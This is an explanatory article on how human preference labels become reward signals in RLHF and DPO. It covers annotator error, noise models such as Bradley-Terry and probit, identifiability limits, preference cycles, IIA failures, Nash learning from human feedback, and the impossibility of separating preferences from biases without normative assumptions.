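# Modelling human error in the preference data used to train AI systems

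## How human comparisons become a training signal

Preference data are records of which of two or more outputs a person judged better. Chatbot developers collect them because computers have no test for many of the qualities they want in an answer, such as clarity or tact, while most people can tell which of two answers is clearer. The people who make these judgements are called annotators, and most are paid. Their judgements carry information about what people want, but some are wrong. Training a system on this data therefore requires assuming a rule for how often annotators pick the better output, given how much better it is. This rule is called the noise model, and a training pipeline contains one even if its designers gave it little thought.

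Suppose a user asks a chatbot why a loaf of bread did not rise, and the chatbot produces two answers. Answer A names dead yeast and a cold kitchen as the likely causes. Answer B is longer and friendlier, but vague. An annotator reads both and picks A. The dataset records only the user's question, the chosen answer and the rejected one.

The label then helps to train a reward model, usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model until chosen answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. The number estimates the reward, meaning how good the answer is by the annotator's true preferences. Next, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No annotator needs to look at these answers. The verdict on the bread question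 therefore influences replies on other subjects, such as tax forms and broken bicycles, to the extent that the reward model treats them as similar.

This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with about 40 contractors and 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. To save time, annotators ranked between four and nine answers at once, and the researchers split each ranking into all its possible pairs, which gave 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. When the researchers shuffled these pairs together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted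 after a single pass through the data, meaning that it fitted its training examples too closely to predict new ones well. The 36 pairs from one ranking provide less information than 36 separate judgements because they are strongly correlated.

### How annotators work now

The basic task has changed little since. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation published by the technology news site 404 Media on 14 September, described hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They summarise what they believe the user was asking for, then rate and critique a set of generated answers. According to Clubic, a French technology site that drew on the investigation, there are four answers in the set. The annotator has to point out at least three things that fit or miss the behaviour OpenAI wants, and scores each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve).

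Scores still have to be turned into comparisons. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, calls collecting and processing preference data the most opaque part of modern training, so outsiders can only guess what any one company does with its scores. Lambert adds that in practice almost everyone trains on pairs, with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Four answers with scores of 6, 4, 4 and 2 would give five such pairs and one tie. These pairs show that the answer with a 6 beat the other three, but not that it beat the 2 by more than the 4s. The learner has to estimate the size of the difference from how often answers of each sort win.

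Reviewers' working conditions can easily lead to mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that one reviewer on OpenAI's Project Lily found the work "very rote", with guidelines that keep changing and often contradict themselves. Reviewers on the project flag obvious factual mistakes but do not grade accuracy beyond that. Outside OpenAI's own projects, an annotator on the gig-work platform Outlier told Nieman Lab about rating real, anonymised chats from products like Meta AI and ChatGPT against a rubric. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* reposts a newspaper report on a contractor who rated Google's AI products and had to finish dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each.

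Some of the judgements may not be human. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, and that some had lost their work for using a chatbot to do it. One of them admitted doing so. Another contractor, who had helped train models for various companies, told Cox of choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. These accounts come from four anonymous workers and don't show how common either practice is.

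### From a choice to a number

The standard noise model is the logistic model, which also goes by the names Bradley-Terry and Boltzmann-rational:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that the annotator picks answer A over answer B, r_A and r_B are the true rewards of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how closely choices follow the difference in reward. At β = 0 the annotator is guessing, and the probability is one half whatever the rewards are. When β is large, the annotator picks the better answer almost every time. The probability is an S-shaped function of the difference in reward, steep where the answers are close in quality and flat where one is clearly better.

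The formula also runs backwards, from an observed rate to a reward gap:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β(r_A − r_B)

If 75% of annotators pick A over B, the odds are 3 to 1, and with β at 1 the gap is ln 3, about 1.10. If 90% pick A, the odds are 9 to 1 and the gap is 2.20, exactly twice as large. If every annotator picked A, the formula would give an infinite gap. So the minority choices give the learner a scale, and its estimate of how much better one answer is depends on a theory of why some people chose the other. A differently shaped curve would give a different gap for the same 75%.

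Comparison labels cannot determine the scale of the rewards or their absolute level, however many are collected. A rate of 75% fits a reward gap of 1.10 with β at 1 and a gap of 0.55 with β at 2 equally well, because the data determine only the product of β and the gap. Adding the same amount to both rewards also leaves the rate unchanged. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) state in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that only reward differences are identifiable, that is, recoverable from unlimited data of this kind. Developers usually set β to 1 for every annotator, so the fitted rewards include the scale, although some researchers estimate a separate β for each annotator.

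To fit the reward model, they minimise the following loss, averaged over all the pairs in the dataset:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer that won the comparison, y_l is the one that lost, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the same S-shaped curve with β = 1. The logarithm turns the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice into a penalty, which is 0.29 if that probability was 75% and 1.39 if it was 25%.

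During fitting, each label pushes the estimated gap in favour of the answer the annotator chose, with a force equal to the probability that the model gave to the other answer. The estimate settles when the pushes balance. Suppose 100 annotators judged the two bread answers and 75 chose A. At a gap of 1.10, the 75 labels for A each push upwards with a force of 0.25, and the 25 labels for B each push downwards with a force of 0.75, so both sides total 18.75. Each unexpected label therefore counts three times as much as an expected one in this example. This helps correct a mistaken model, but it does harm when the unexpected label is an annotator's error.

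### From the number to the chatbot

The last step changes the chatbot's policy, the rule by which it chooses what to output. Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model as it stood before this step. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from. Its weight is written τ here; many papers call it β, but it has nothing to do with the rationality coefficient. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known exact solution to this problem:

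new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(r / τ) / Z

Z depends only on the prompt and makes the probabilities sum to one. With the gap of 1.10 from the bread example and τ at 1, training triples the odds of answer A relative to answer B. With τ at 0.1, training multiplies those odds by 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049. Although a quarter of the annotators preferred B, the finished chatbot would almost never write it at that setting unless the original model had overwhelmingly favoured it.

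Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses the same solution to skip the reward model. Rearranged, the equation gives the reward of an answer as τ times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The loss contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss in which the chatbot's own probabilities stand in for the reward:

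loss = −log σ(τ log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − τ log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is the model before this step. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but it makes the same assumption about annotators. It still uses the logistic curve and still gives extra weight to surprising labels. Rafailov and colleagues show that a pair gets more weight the more wrongly the current policy orders it.

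### Where the formula came from

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each item a person judges produces a fluctuating impression, and that the person picks the item that makes the stronger impression at that moment. He assumed that the fluctuations followed a normal distribution. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used the logistic form to rank items from paired comparisons. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived a rule of the same form from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden connected this rule to Thurstone's model by showing which distribution of independent fluctuations produces logistic choices.

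None of them had the training of AI systems in mind. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) justifies the logistic model for that purpose. It considers a person with limited attention who settles for a good enough option, so that the reward of the choice falls short of the best available by some average amount, ε. Many choice rules share the same ε. Jeon and colleagues take the one with the greatest entropy, because it adds no further assumption about how the person chooses. That rule is the logistic model, with β fixed by ε. In the bread example, an annotator who picks the worse answer a quarter of the time loses 1.10 in reward on those occasions, an average shortfall of about 0.27, which corresponds to β = 1. For an annotator who flips a coin, the average shortfall is 0.55 and β is zero.

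The argument holds when the learner knows only a person's average shortfall, but more is known about real annotators. According to Lambert, their preferences do not behave like a fixed scale. They drift during and after labelling, depend on how the interface frames the question, and can be circular when the material is complicated, so that an annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Random error, inconsistency and systematic error

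An annotator with ten minutes for each task who means to click A but clicks B has made a random error. The logistic model already allows for some random error, so more labels bring the estimate closer to the truth. If the true rate is 75%, then 100 independent labels give the gap of 1.10 with a standard error of 0.23, and 10,000 labels reduce that error to 0.02. Developers rarely collect so many labels on a single pair, but the reward model achieves a similar effect by pooling pairs whose answers share features. Liu and colleagues set out the general result, which holds when the noise model is right. But if one label in five came from somebody choosing at random, like the contractor who spoke to Cox, the rate would drop from 75% to 70% and the estimated gap to 0.85. The answers would stay in the same order, but more data would not correct the gap unless the learner allowed for the guessing.

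Judgements are inconsistent when no single set of rewards fits them. Suppose the guidelines first ask for warmth, and 75% of annotators pick the friendly answer, B. A month later, a new version warns against padding, and 75% pick the other answer, A. With equal numbers of labels from each month, the overall rate is 50% and the estimated reward gap is zero, which is wrong under either version. Collecting more labels in the same proportions makes this estimate more precise but does not correct it. Different proportions would give a different estimate, so the learned reward depends partly on when the company updated its guidelines.

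Systematic error consistently pushes labels in one direction. Since Project Lily's reviewers do not check facts beyond obvious mistakes, a well-written answer with a subtle falsehood can beat a plainer one that is true. If it wins two times in three, the learner will score the false answer higher by ln 2, about 0.69, and statistical confidence in that ranking will be greater with 10,000 labels than with 100.

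Agreement between annotators doesn't show that their choices are correct. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and all annotators had the same leanings, each would have picked the favoured answer about 84% of the time. The agreement rate would be the same if the favoured answer were always the worse one. Annotators who secretly passed their work to the same chatbot would probably agree more often, but they would share the chatbot's errors.

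## One set of labels read through different noise models

Suppose the annotators who judged the two answers about bread also see a third. Answer C is a copy of B, the long and friendly one, with a clumsy sentence added. Annotators pick A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, and nobody has compared A with C. Even if enough people have judged both pairs to make sampling error negligible, a learner can't work out from the labels how much better A is than B without adopting a noise model.

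Under the logistic model with β at 1, each gap is again 1.10. Gaps add up, so A lies 2.20 above C, and the model predicts that annotators would pick A over C 90% of the time.

Thurstone's normally distributed impressions lead to the probit model, P(A over B) = Φ(r_A − r_B), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. A rate of 75% now means a gap of 0.67, and two such gaps predict a rate of 91% for A over C. The gaps are smaller than the logistic ones only because this model uses a different unit of reward, the standard deviation of the noise. The two models are hard to distinguish from data, since it would take about 2,800 labels on A and C before their predictions differed by two standard errors.

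In a constant-slip model, annotators always see which answer is better but click the wrong button a quarter of the time, however large the gap. The model predicts that they will choose A over C 75% of the time. If annotators choose correctly more often than not, the labels reveal only the order A, B, C, so B could be almost as good as A or barely better than C. Correcting for a known slip rate still yields only an order. A hundred labels comparing A and C would usually be enough to tell this model from the logistic one.

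All three models apply one rule to every pair, but real pairs differ in how hard they are to judge. B and C share nearly every word, so an annotator has only one sentence to consider. A and B differ in length, tone and content, and an annotator must weigh accuracy against warmth to choose between them. Suppose the noise in any comparison with A has twice the standard deviation of the noise between B and C. The same 75% preference rate then implies that A leads B by 1.35, while B still leads C by 0.67. The predicted rate for A over C falls to 84%.

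A decision can turn on this. Say a developer has two versions of the chatbot. One always writes B. The other attempts a precise diagnosis, which comes out as good as A 40% of the time and as bad as C the other 60%. Training favours the version with the higher average reward. With C's reward set to zero, the comparison looks like this:

| Noise model | A's lead over B | B's lead over C | Predicted rate, A over C | B's reward against the gamble's average |
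|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.10 | 1.10 | 90% | 1.10 against 0.88: B wins |
| Probit | 0.67 | 0.67 | 91% | 0.67 against 0.54: B wins |
| Constant 25% slip | any positive number | any positive number | 75% | undetermined |
| Probit, comparisons with A twice as noisy | 1.35 | 0.67 | 84% | 0.67 against 0.81: the gamble wins |

The gamble beats B when its chance of producing A is greater than the difference in value between B and C divided by the difference between A and C. That threshold is one half if B is midway between A and C, and one third if the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C. A gamble with a 40% chance of A therefore loses to B in the first case and beats it in the second.

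The logistic and probit models agree about the gamble because both observed rates are 75%, and any single curve turns equal rates into equal gaps. They can disagree when the rates differ. If A beat B 90% of the time and B beat C 60% of the time, the threshold would be 15.6% under the logistic model and 16.5% under the probit. The models would then disagree only about gambles with a chance of A in that narrow range, such as 16%. In this example, the exact shape of the curve matters much less than whether some pairs are noisier than others.

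### What mistakes reveal

An annotator who never erred would pick A over B, B over C and A over C every time. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit those choices, and so do rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0. In the logistic model, people err more often when two answers are close in reward, so the error rate indicates how close they are. If errors are equally common at every distance, the error rate doesn't indicate this.

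Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They studied multi-step tasks in which a person compares stretches of behaviour by their total reward, and asked which changes to the reward would leave an unlimited supply of data unchanged. With logistic noise and a known β, comparisons of all possible stretches determine the reward of every step that can happen. Error-free comparisons can determine less, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes the data. In some environments, any change that keeps zero at zero and preserves the order of the step rewards also leaves the data unchanged.

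Knowing the order of outcomes is enough to choose among them when they are certain, but not when actions have uncertain results. Skalse and colleagues single out error-free comparisons as insufficient in the uncertain case. One remedy is to have the error-free annotator compare gambles. Someone who is indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C places B halfway between them, and someone who is indifferent when the chance of A is one-third places B a third of the way from C to A. These choices determine total rewards except for their scale and zero point, provided people judge gambles by their average reward.

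The advantage of noisy labels also depends on knowing the form of the noise. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result for the logistic model relies heavily on the model's precise form and on unlimited data. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes the logistic model as assuming "a particular type of structured noise", and also gives a method for fitting a reward to error-free preferences by linear programming.

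Some methods assume less about the curve. If one unknown increasing curve applies to every pair, equal rates still mean equal gaps, and a learner with enough answers can measure larger gaps by adding up equal smaller ones. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) develops this idea for language models. It leaves the curve unspecified and recovers the reward up to a scale and a constant for each prompt, as long as the best policy is among those that training can represent. If noise is unequal, no single curve applies and the method's assumption fails. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) requires only that preference rises with reward. It estimates which of two policies is better, but not by how much, and uses that to improve the policy.

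### Zero point and scale

The logistic model leaves the scale and absolute level of the rewards open, and so does any other increasing curve. The proof takes one line. Let P(A over B) = F(β(r_A − r_B)), where F is any strictly increasing curve. Choose any number b and any positive number c. Replace every reward r with c·r + b, and replace β with β/c. Then:

(β/c) × [(c·r_A + b) − (c·r_B + b)] = β(r_A − r_B)

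Both sets of rewards give every pair the same probability, so no number of labels can favour one set over the other. If β is the same for all pairs, inverting F turns each observed rate into β times the reward gap, so only the scale of the gaps is unknown. If each pair has its own unknown β, the labels determine only the order of the rewards. For example, if A is chosen over B 75% of the time, any positive lead of A over B fits that rate, given a suitable β.

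The missing zero point and scale matter little when training on a single prompt. Adding a constant to all the rewards does not change the policy, and doubling them has the same effect as halving the penalty weight τ, which developers can tune by trial and error anyway. Neither change affects how the gamble ranks against B.

The labels, however, are not enough to tell whether any of the three answers is good enough to send. Adding the same constant to all three rewards leaves the fit unchanged, so rewards of 2.2, 1.1 and 0 fit the labels exactly as well as −7.8, −8.9 and −10. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, so comparisons within each prompt cannot establish whether the chatbot is better at bread than at tax forms. The logistic result of Skalse and colleagues avoids this problem because its comparisons include a step of behaviour against an empty stretch, whose reward is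 zero by definition. Chatbot annotators have no equivalent zero-reward option to compare with an answer.

### Anchoring judgements

Judgements of single answers can supply what comparisons lack. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model in which each answer has both an average reward r and a standard deviation s, which says how much its perceived quality varies:

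P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

The unequal-noise reading of the bread example is a case of this, with s² at 3.5 for A and 0.5 for each of the others. Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons stay the same if all the averages rise by the same amount, or if all the averages and standard deviations grow by the same factor. The ambiguity is greater with only three answers, because fixing the zero point and scale leaves four unknowns and there are only three pairs to compare.

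Their solution adds two yes-or-no judgements about each answer, on whether it clears a low bar, t₁, and whether it clears a high bar, t₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the normal curve that correspond to the shares of judgements clearing each bar. Two equations then determine the two unknowns:

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = t₁ + s·z₁

If the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84% of judgements place an answer above the low bar and 50% above the high one, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the answer's average r and standard deviation s are both 1. If the shares for another answer are 69% and 50%, its average is also 1, but its standard deviation is 2. The bars set the zero point and the unit, so a different pair of bars would give different numbers for the same opinions.

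In simulations, where the true values were known, the method recovered both the average and the variance using two anchors. On four real datasets with divided votes, it predicted preferences better than competing methods and led to better results in later training. Existing datasets mostly lack judgements of this kind, so Fang and colleagues constructed them from the scores of other reward models or of judges such as language models, and set the bars at chosen percentiles. The real-data results therefore show that the extra scores help, but they are weaker evidence that the fitted variance describes the original annotators. The method also assumes that an answer's perceived quality varies as much when someone judges it alone as when they compare it with another.

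### Cycles

So far some set of rewards has always fitted the labels. Now suppose that annotators finally compare A with C, and most of them pick C. No rewards can produce A over B, B over C and C over A, because the three gaps round the circle have to cancel:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

Under the logistic model, the log-odds around a cycle of three answers must therefore add up to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes a cycle in which each answer beats the next one two-thirds of the time, which gives a sum of 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. Replacing the logistic curve with another does not help, because any model that passes reward differences through a curve rules out cycles in advance, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out.

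Preferences can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three people. One ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, so two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. In such a cycle, the rates at which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A cannot add up to more than 2, because each ranking agrees with at most two of these preferences. The three rates therefore cannot all exceed two thirds. If C beat A 75% of the time in the bread example, the rates would add up to 2.25, so some annotators would have to be inconsistent, or the people or the guidelines would have to differ between comparisons.

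Logistic training still returns a reward in these cases, but that reward depends on which pairs the developer collected. With equal numbers of all three pairs from the two-in-three cycle, the fitted rewards are equal. With labels only for A against B and B against C, the fitted reward falls by 0.69 from A to B and again from B to C, so the model predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C when the true figure is 33%. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the logistic model cannot match the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward changes with the mix of answers in the training data.

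How often this happens in practice is less clear. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the probability of a majority cycle approaches one as the number of answers grows. One version of the proof draws each person's ranking at random with all orders equally likely, which poorly describes people who read the same guidelines. Another version allows some orders to be more likely than others. Even if there is a cycle among thousands of answers, it may not include the best ones.

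How well the reward model can tell answers apart also matters. If it cannot distinguish C from A, it gives them the same reward, which hides the cycle but makes its prediction for that pair wrong. Dong and colleagues split the reward model's avoidable error into a part caused by treating different answers as the same and a part caused by conflicts that no reward can fit. On data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, finer representations reduced the first part and increased the second. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

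### When a third answer appears

The logistic model extends to a choice among several answers by giving each a probability proportional to exp(r). This assumes Luce's axiom, now usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which states that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that preferences about text cannot obey the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because almost any message has near-duplicates. In their example, half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If people are offered the words "dog", "cat" and "feline", half should still choose "dog", and the other half should split between "cat" and "feline". A logistic model with equal rewards for all three words gives each a third of the choices.

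The error can reverse a ranking. Suppose people choose among three answers, two of which are nearly identical. If 60% of people prefer that kind of answer and split evenly between the two, each gets 30% of the choices and the third answer gets 40%. The logistic model then gives the minority's answer the highest reward, by ln(4/3), or 0.29. If people had seen only one answer of each kind, the majority's answer would have led by ln(3/2), or 0.41.

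*RLHF and IIA* tests this with the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to favour informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones 30%. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases, but one trained on sets of one short answer and three informative ones did so in less than 50%. The simulated annotators still chose an informative answer about 70% of the time, but their choices were now split among three near-copies. The experiment shows how the fitting goes wrong, but it did not measure whether human readers behave in the same way. The claim that they do rests on an argument from synonyms.

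Turning each choice into pairs doesn't fix the problem if the developer only pairs the chosen answer with each rejected one. In the example with shares of 30%, 30% and 40%, the minority's answer still gets four wins for every three by either near-copy. Full rankings, like those OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, avoid this because the 60% who prefer the near-copies rank both above the other answer, and the pairs include those preferences.

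People's preferences can also change with the options they are shown. In the attraction effect, which *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) traces to a 1982 study by Huber and colleagues, adding an option that is plainly worse than one of the original two, but not plainly worse than the other, reverses the choice between them. Answer C is such an option. It is clearly worse than B, which it copies, but harder to compare with A, so showing all three together might lead people to prefer B to A. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the original experiments as choices between items with attributes such as quality and price, and the effect may not be the same size for chatbot answers. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, note a large experimental literature on such effects and extend the logistic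 model to allow for them.

Showing annotators only two answers at a time keeps decoys off the screen, but other answers in the dataset can still affect how those two are ranked. When all pairs are equally common, the logistic fit ranks answers by their average win rate. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and beats a new answer, D, 55% of the time, while B beats D 95% of the time. Most annotators prefer A to either alternative, but B gets the higher reward because its average win rate is 67.5% and A's is 57.5%. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found a similar reversal in a simulation. RLHF almost always produced the majority's choice when there were two options, but almost always produced the other of the original two after a third was added.

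### Learning preferences without a reward

A developer doesn't have to fit a single reward to such data. Munos and colleagues train a general preference model, which takes two answers together and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. They then look for a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy. This policy is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, hence the name Nash learning from human feedback. In the two-in-three cycle, the solution is to write each answer a third of the time. Against a chatbot that always writes A, this policy ties when it writes A, wins a third of the time when it writes B and wins two thirds of the time when it writes C. Its average is one half, counting a tie as half a win.

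During training, the chatbot writes one answer and a blend of its current and original versions writes the other. The predicted probability that the chatbot's answer wins replaces the reward. In a text summarisation test judged by Google's PaLM 2, the best version beat an RLHF system about 60% of the time, while some other versions lost to the RLHF system. Munos and colleagues say the experiment was not meant to show that either approach is better.

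Nash learning can represent cyclic preferences, and with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, its result does not depend on which pairs the developer sampled. Its policy also changes gradually as the annotator population changes, whereas RLHF, when two answers are nearly tied, can switch from always giving one to always giving the other after a tiny change in who the annotators are. In the *Jackpot!* simulation, the equivalent policy kept choosing the majority's favourite after the third option was added. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that, within its model of differing individuals, Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee for people's average utility. Some variants transform the win rates before solving the game, and *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) derives the condition under which these variants choose only from the smallest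 group of answers that each beat every answer outside the group by majority.

The approach gives up any measure of how much better one answer is than another. In the bread example, B beats the gamble with probability 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75, or 55%. A Nash learner therefore chooses B, even if comparisons with A are twice as noisy and the gamble has the higher average reward. Munos and colleagues show that winning comparisons and maximizing average reward can conflict even when the logistic model is exactly right. In their example, a mixture yields a reward of 0 two thirds of the time and ln 9 one third of the time, for an average of 0.73. A certain reward of ln 2, or 0.69, is lower than that average but wins 50.5% of comparisons with the mixture.

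A preference model also reproduces any systematic error in the labels. If annotators usually pick a well-written falsehood over a plain truth, a Nash policy limited to those two responses will always choose the falsehood.

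## Telling what people want apart from the errors they make

The algebra that leaves the scale of the rewards open works equally well with a negative number. Multiplying every reward and β by −1 gives:

(−β) × [(−r_A) − (−r_B)] = β(r_A − r_B)

A reward r with β = 1 therefore predicts exactly the same labels as the reversed reward, −r, with β = −1. If 75% of annotators pick answer A over answer B to the bread question, A may be better by 1.10, with annotators leaning towards the better answer (β = 1), or B may be better by 1.10, with annotators leaning towards the worse one (β = −1). A chatbot trained on the first interpretation would learn to write A, and one trained on the second would learn to write B. Collecting more labels can't show which interpretation is right, because both predict the same labels for every comparison.

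Developers rule out the second reading when they set β to 1. Few people would object, even though an occasional annotator does get things backwards. But developers choose a positive β because of what they already believe about people, and nothing in the labels supports that choice.

### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a much more general form of this problem. It concerns inverse reinforcement learning, where the aim is to infer a person's reward from demonstrations, meaning records of the person doing a task. In this framework, two unknowns produce the behaviour. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner, p, turns the reward function into a policy, π, and contains all the person's skill, biases and blunders. A pair (p, R) is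 compatible with the observed policy if p(R) = π. For preference data, the noise model takes the planner's place, since it turns rewards into label probabilities.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's policy π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that have not come up. Even so, they prove in Theorem 1 that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner (a function that maps rewards to policies). The one-line proof uses a planner that returns π for every reward function. The same proof works for comparisons, because a noise model can return the observed label rates whatever the rewards are.

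Three pairs of this sort, which they call degenerate, are especially simple. Suppose an annotator picks A on the bread question and then, on a question about a flat tyre, means to pick the accurate answer but clicks the other one. The degenerate pairs explain both clicks perfectly:

- The planner ignores the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere. The annotator wants nothing and just happens to click this way.
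- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the annotator does and 0 for anything else. The annotator wanted every click, including the slip.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the annotator does and 0 for anything else. Every click was the one the annotator wanted least.

An AI system that acted on the wrong pair could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this harm by regret, the total reward that the system's policy loses compared with the best possible policy. They use a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted reward signals, which shows that for any policy, some reward function makes the regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

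A choice between two answers, A and B, shows why the worst-case regret is at least half the maximum. With rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when the system writes an answer worth −1 and the other was worth 1. If the system writes A with probability q, its expected regret is 2(1 − q) when A is the good answer and 2q when B is. They add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. Tossing a coin makes both exactly 1, so a system that can't rule out any reward can't do better than guessing in the worst case.

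### Why simple explanations do not help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule doesn't exclude an annotator who always picks what they like least, because that hypothesis is very simple, even if it sounds contrived. They measure the complexity of a pair, made up of a set of preferences and a way of choosing, by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

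Adding one instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, turns a program for any compatible pair into a program for the policy. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs come close to this limit, because each needs only a program for the policy and a short addition, such as "return this whatever the reward". The reward can also be reversed. For any pair (p, R), there is a planner −p that flips the sign of the reward it receives and then plans as p would. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R), and describing it takes only a couple of extra minus signs.

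The true explanation probably takes a longer program, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one anchoring experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to state why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it was in each person. The policy includes what they paid, but not how much of the price was a mistake.

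Armstrong and Mindermann call their main claims about simplicity semi-formal. They prove that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest, and that reversing the reward hardly changes a pair's complexity, but only for programming languages in which a few basic operations have short programs. They leave readers to judge by intuition how short those programs must be. Someone could design a language that encoded the true pair as a single "0" and gave every rival an enormously long code, and researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would exclude it.

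The claim that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture, which they support with qualitative arguments. A formal argument would need a formal definition of a sensible explanation, and that definition would probably solve the whole problem. But the case against Occam's razor doesn't depend on the conjecture. If the true pair were as simple as the degenerate ones, simplicity would still not single it out, because the reversed reward would tie with it.

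Changing the measure of simplicity does not seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs stay near minimum complexity when the measure counts running time as well as length, although for two of them the planner must be able to read the reward function's source code. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not a combination that uses one pair in some situations and another in the rest, which spreads the complexity between planner and reward.

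### Normative assumptions

To choose among compatible pairs, a learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, such as the assumption that β is positive. The learner cannot get them from any amount of observation.

Their example is a hand of poker. Alice holds a very strong hand that loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold those cards. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call.

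Looking inside Alice's head might help. If she were a computer program, one version would estimate her chances of winning from the cards and call when they were above one half. The other would estimate them from Bob's behaviour and call when they were below one half. But an observer could tell the versions apart only by assuming that a variable named "probability of winning" represents her chance of winning. In practice, people would watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting this new behaviour also requires normative assumptions.

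People nevertheless distinguish what others want from the errors they make every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and, since their theorem applies to human observers too, conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from watching behaviour. This is encouraging for developers because, if nearly everyone would recognise the click on the flat-tyre question as a slip, a learner can use the assumption behind that judgement without anyone having to derive it from data.

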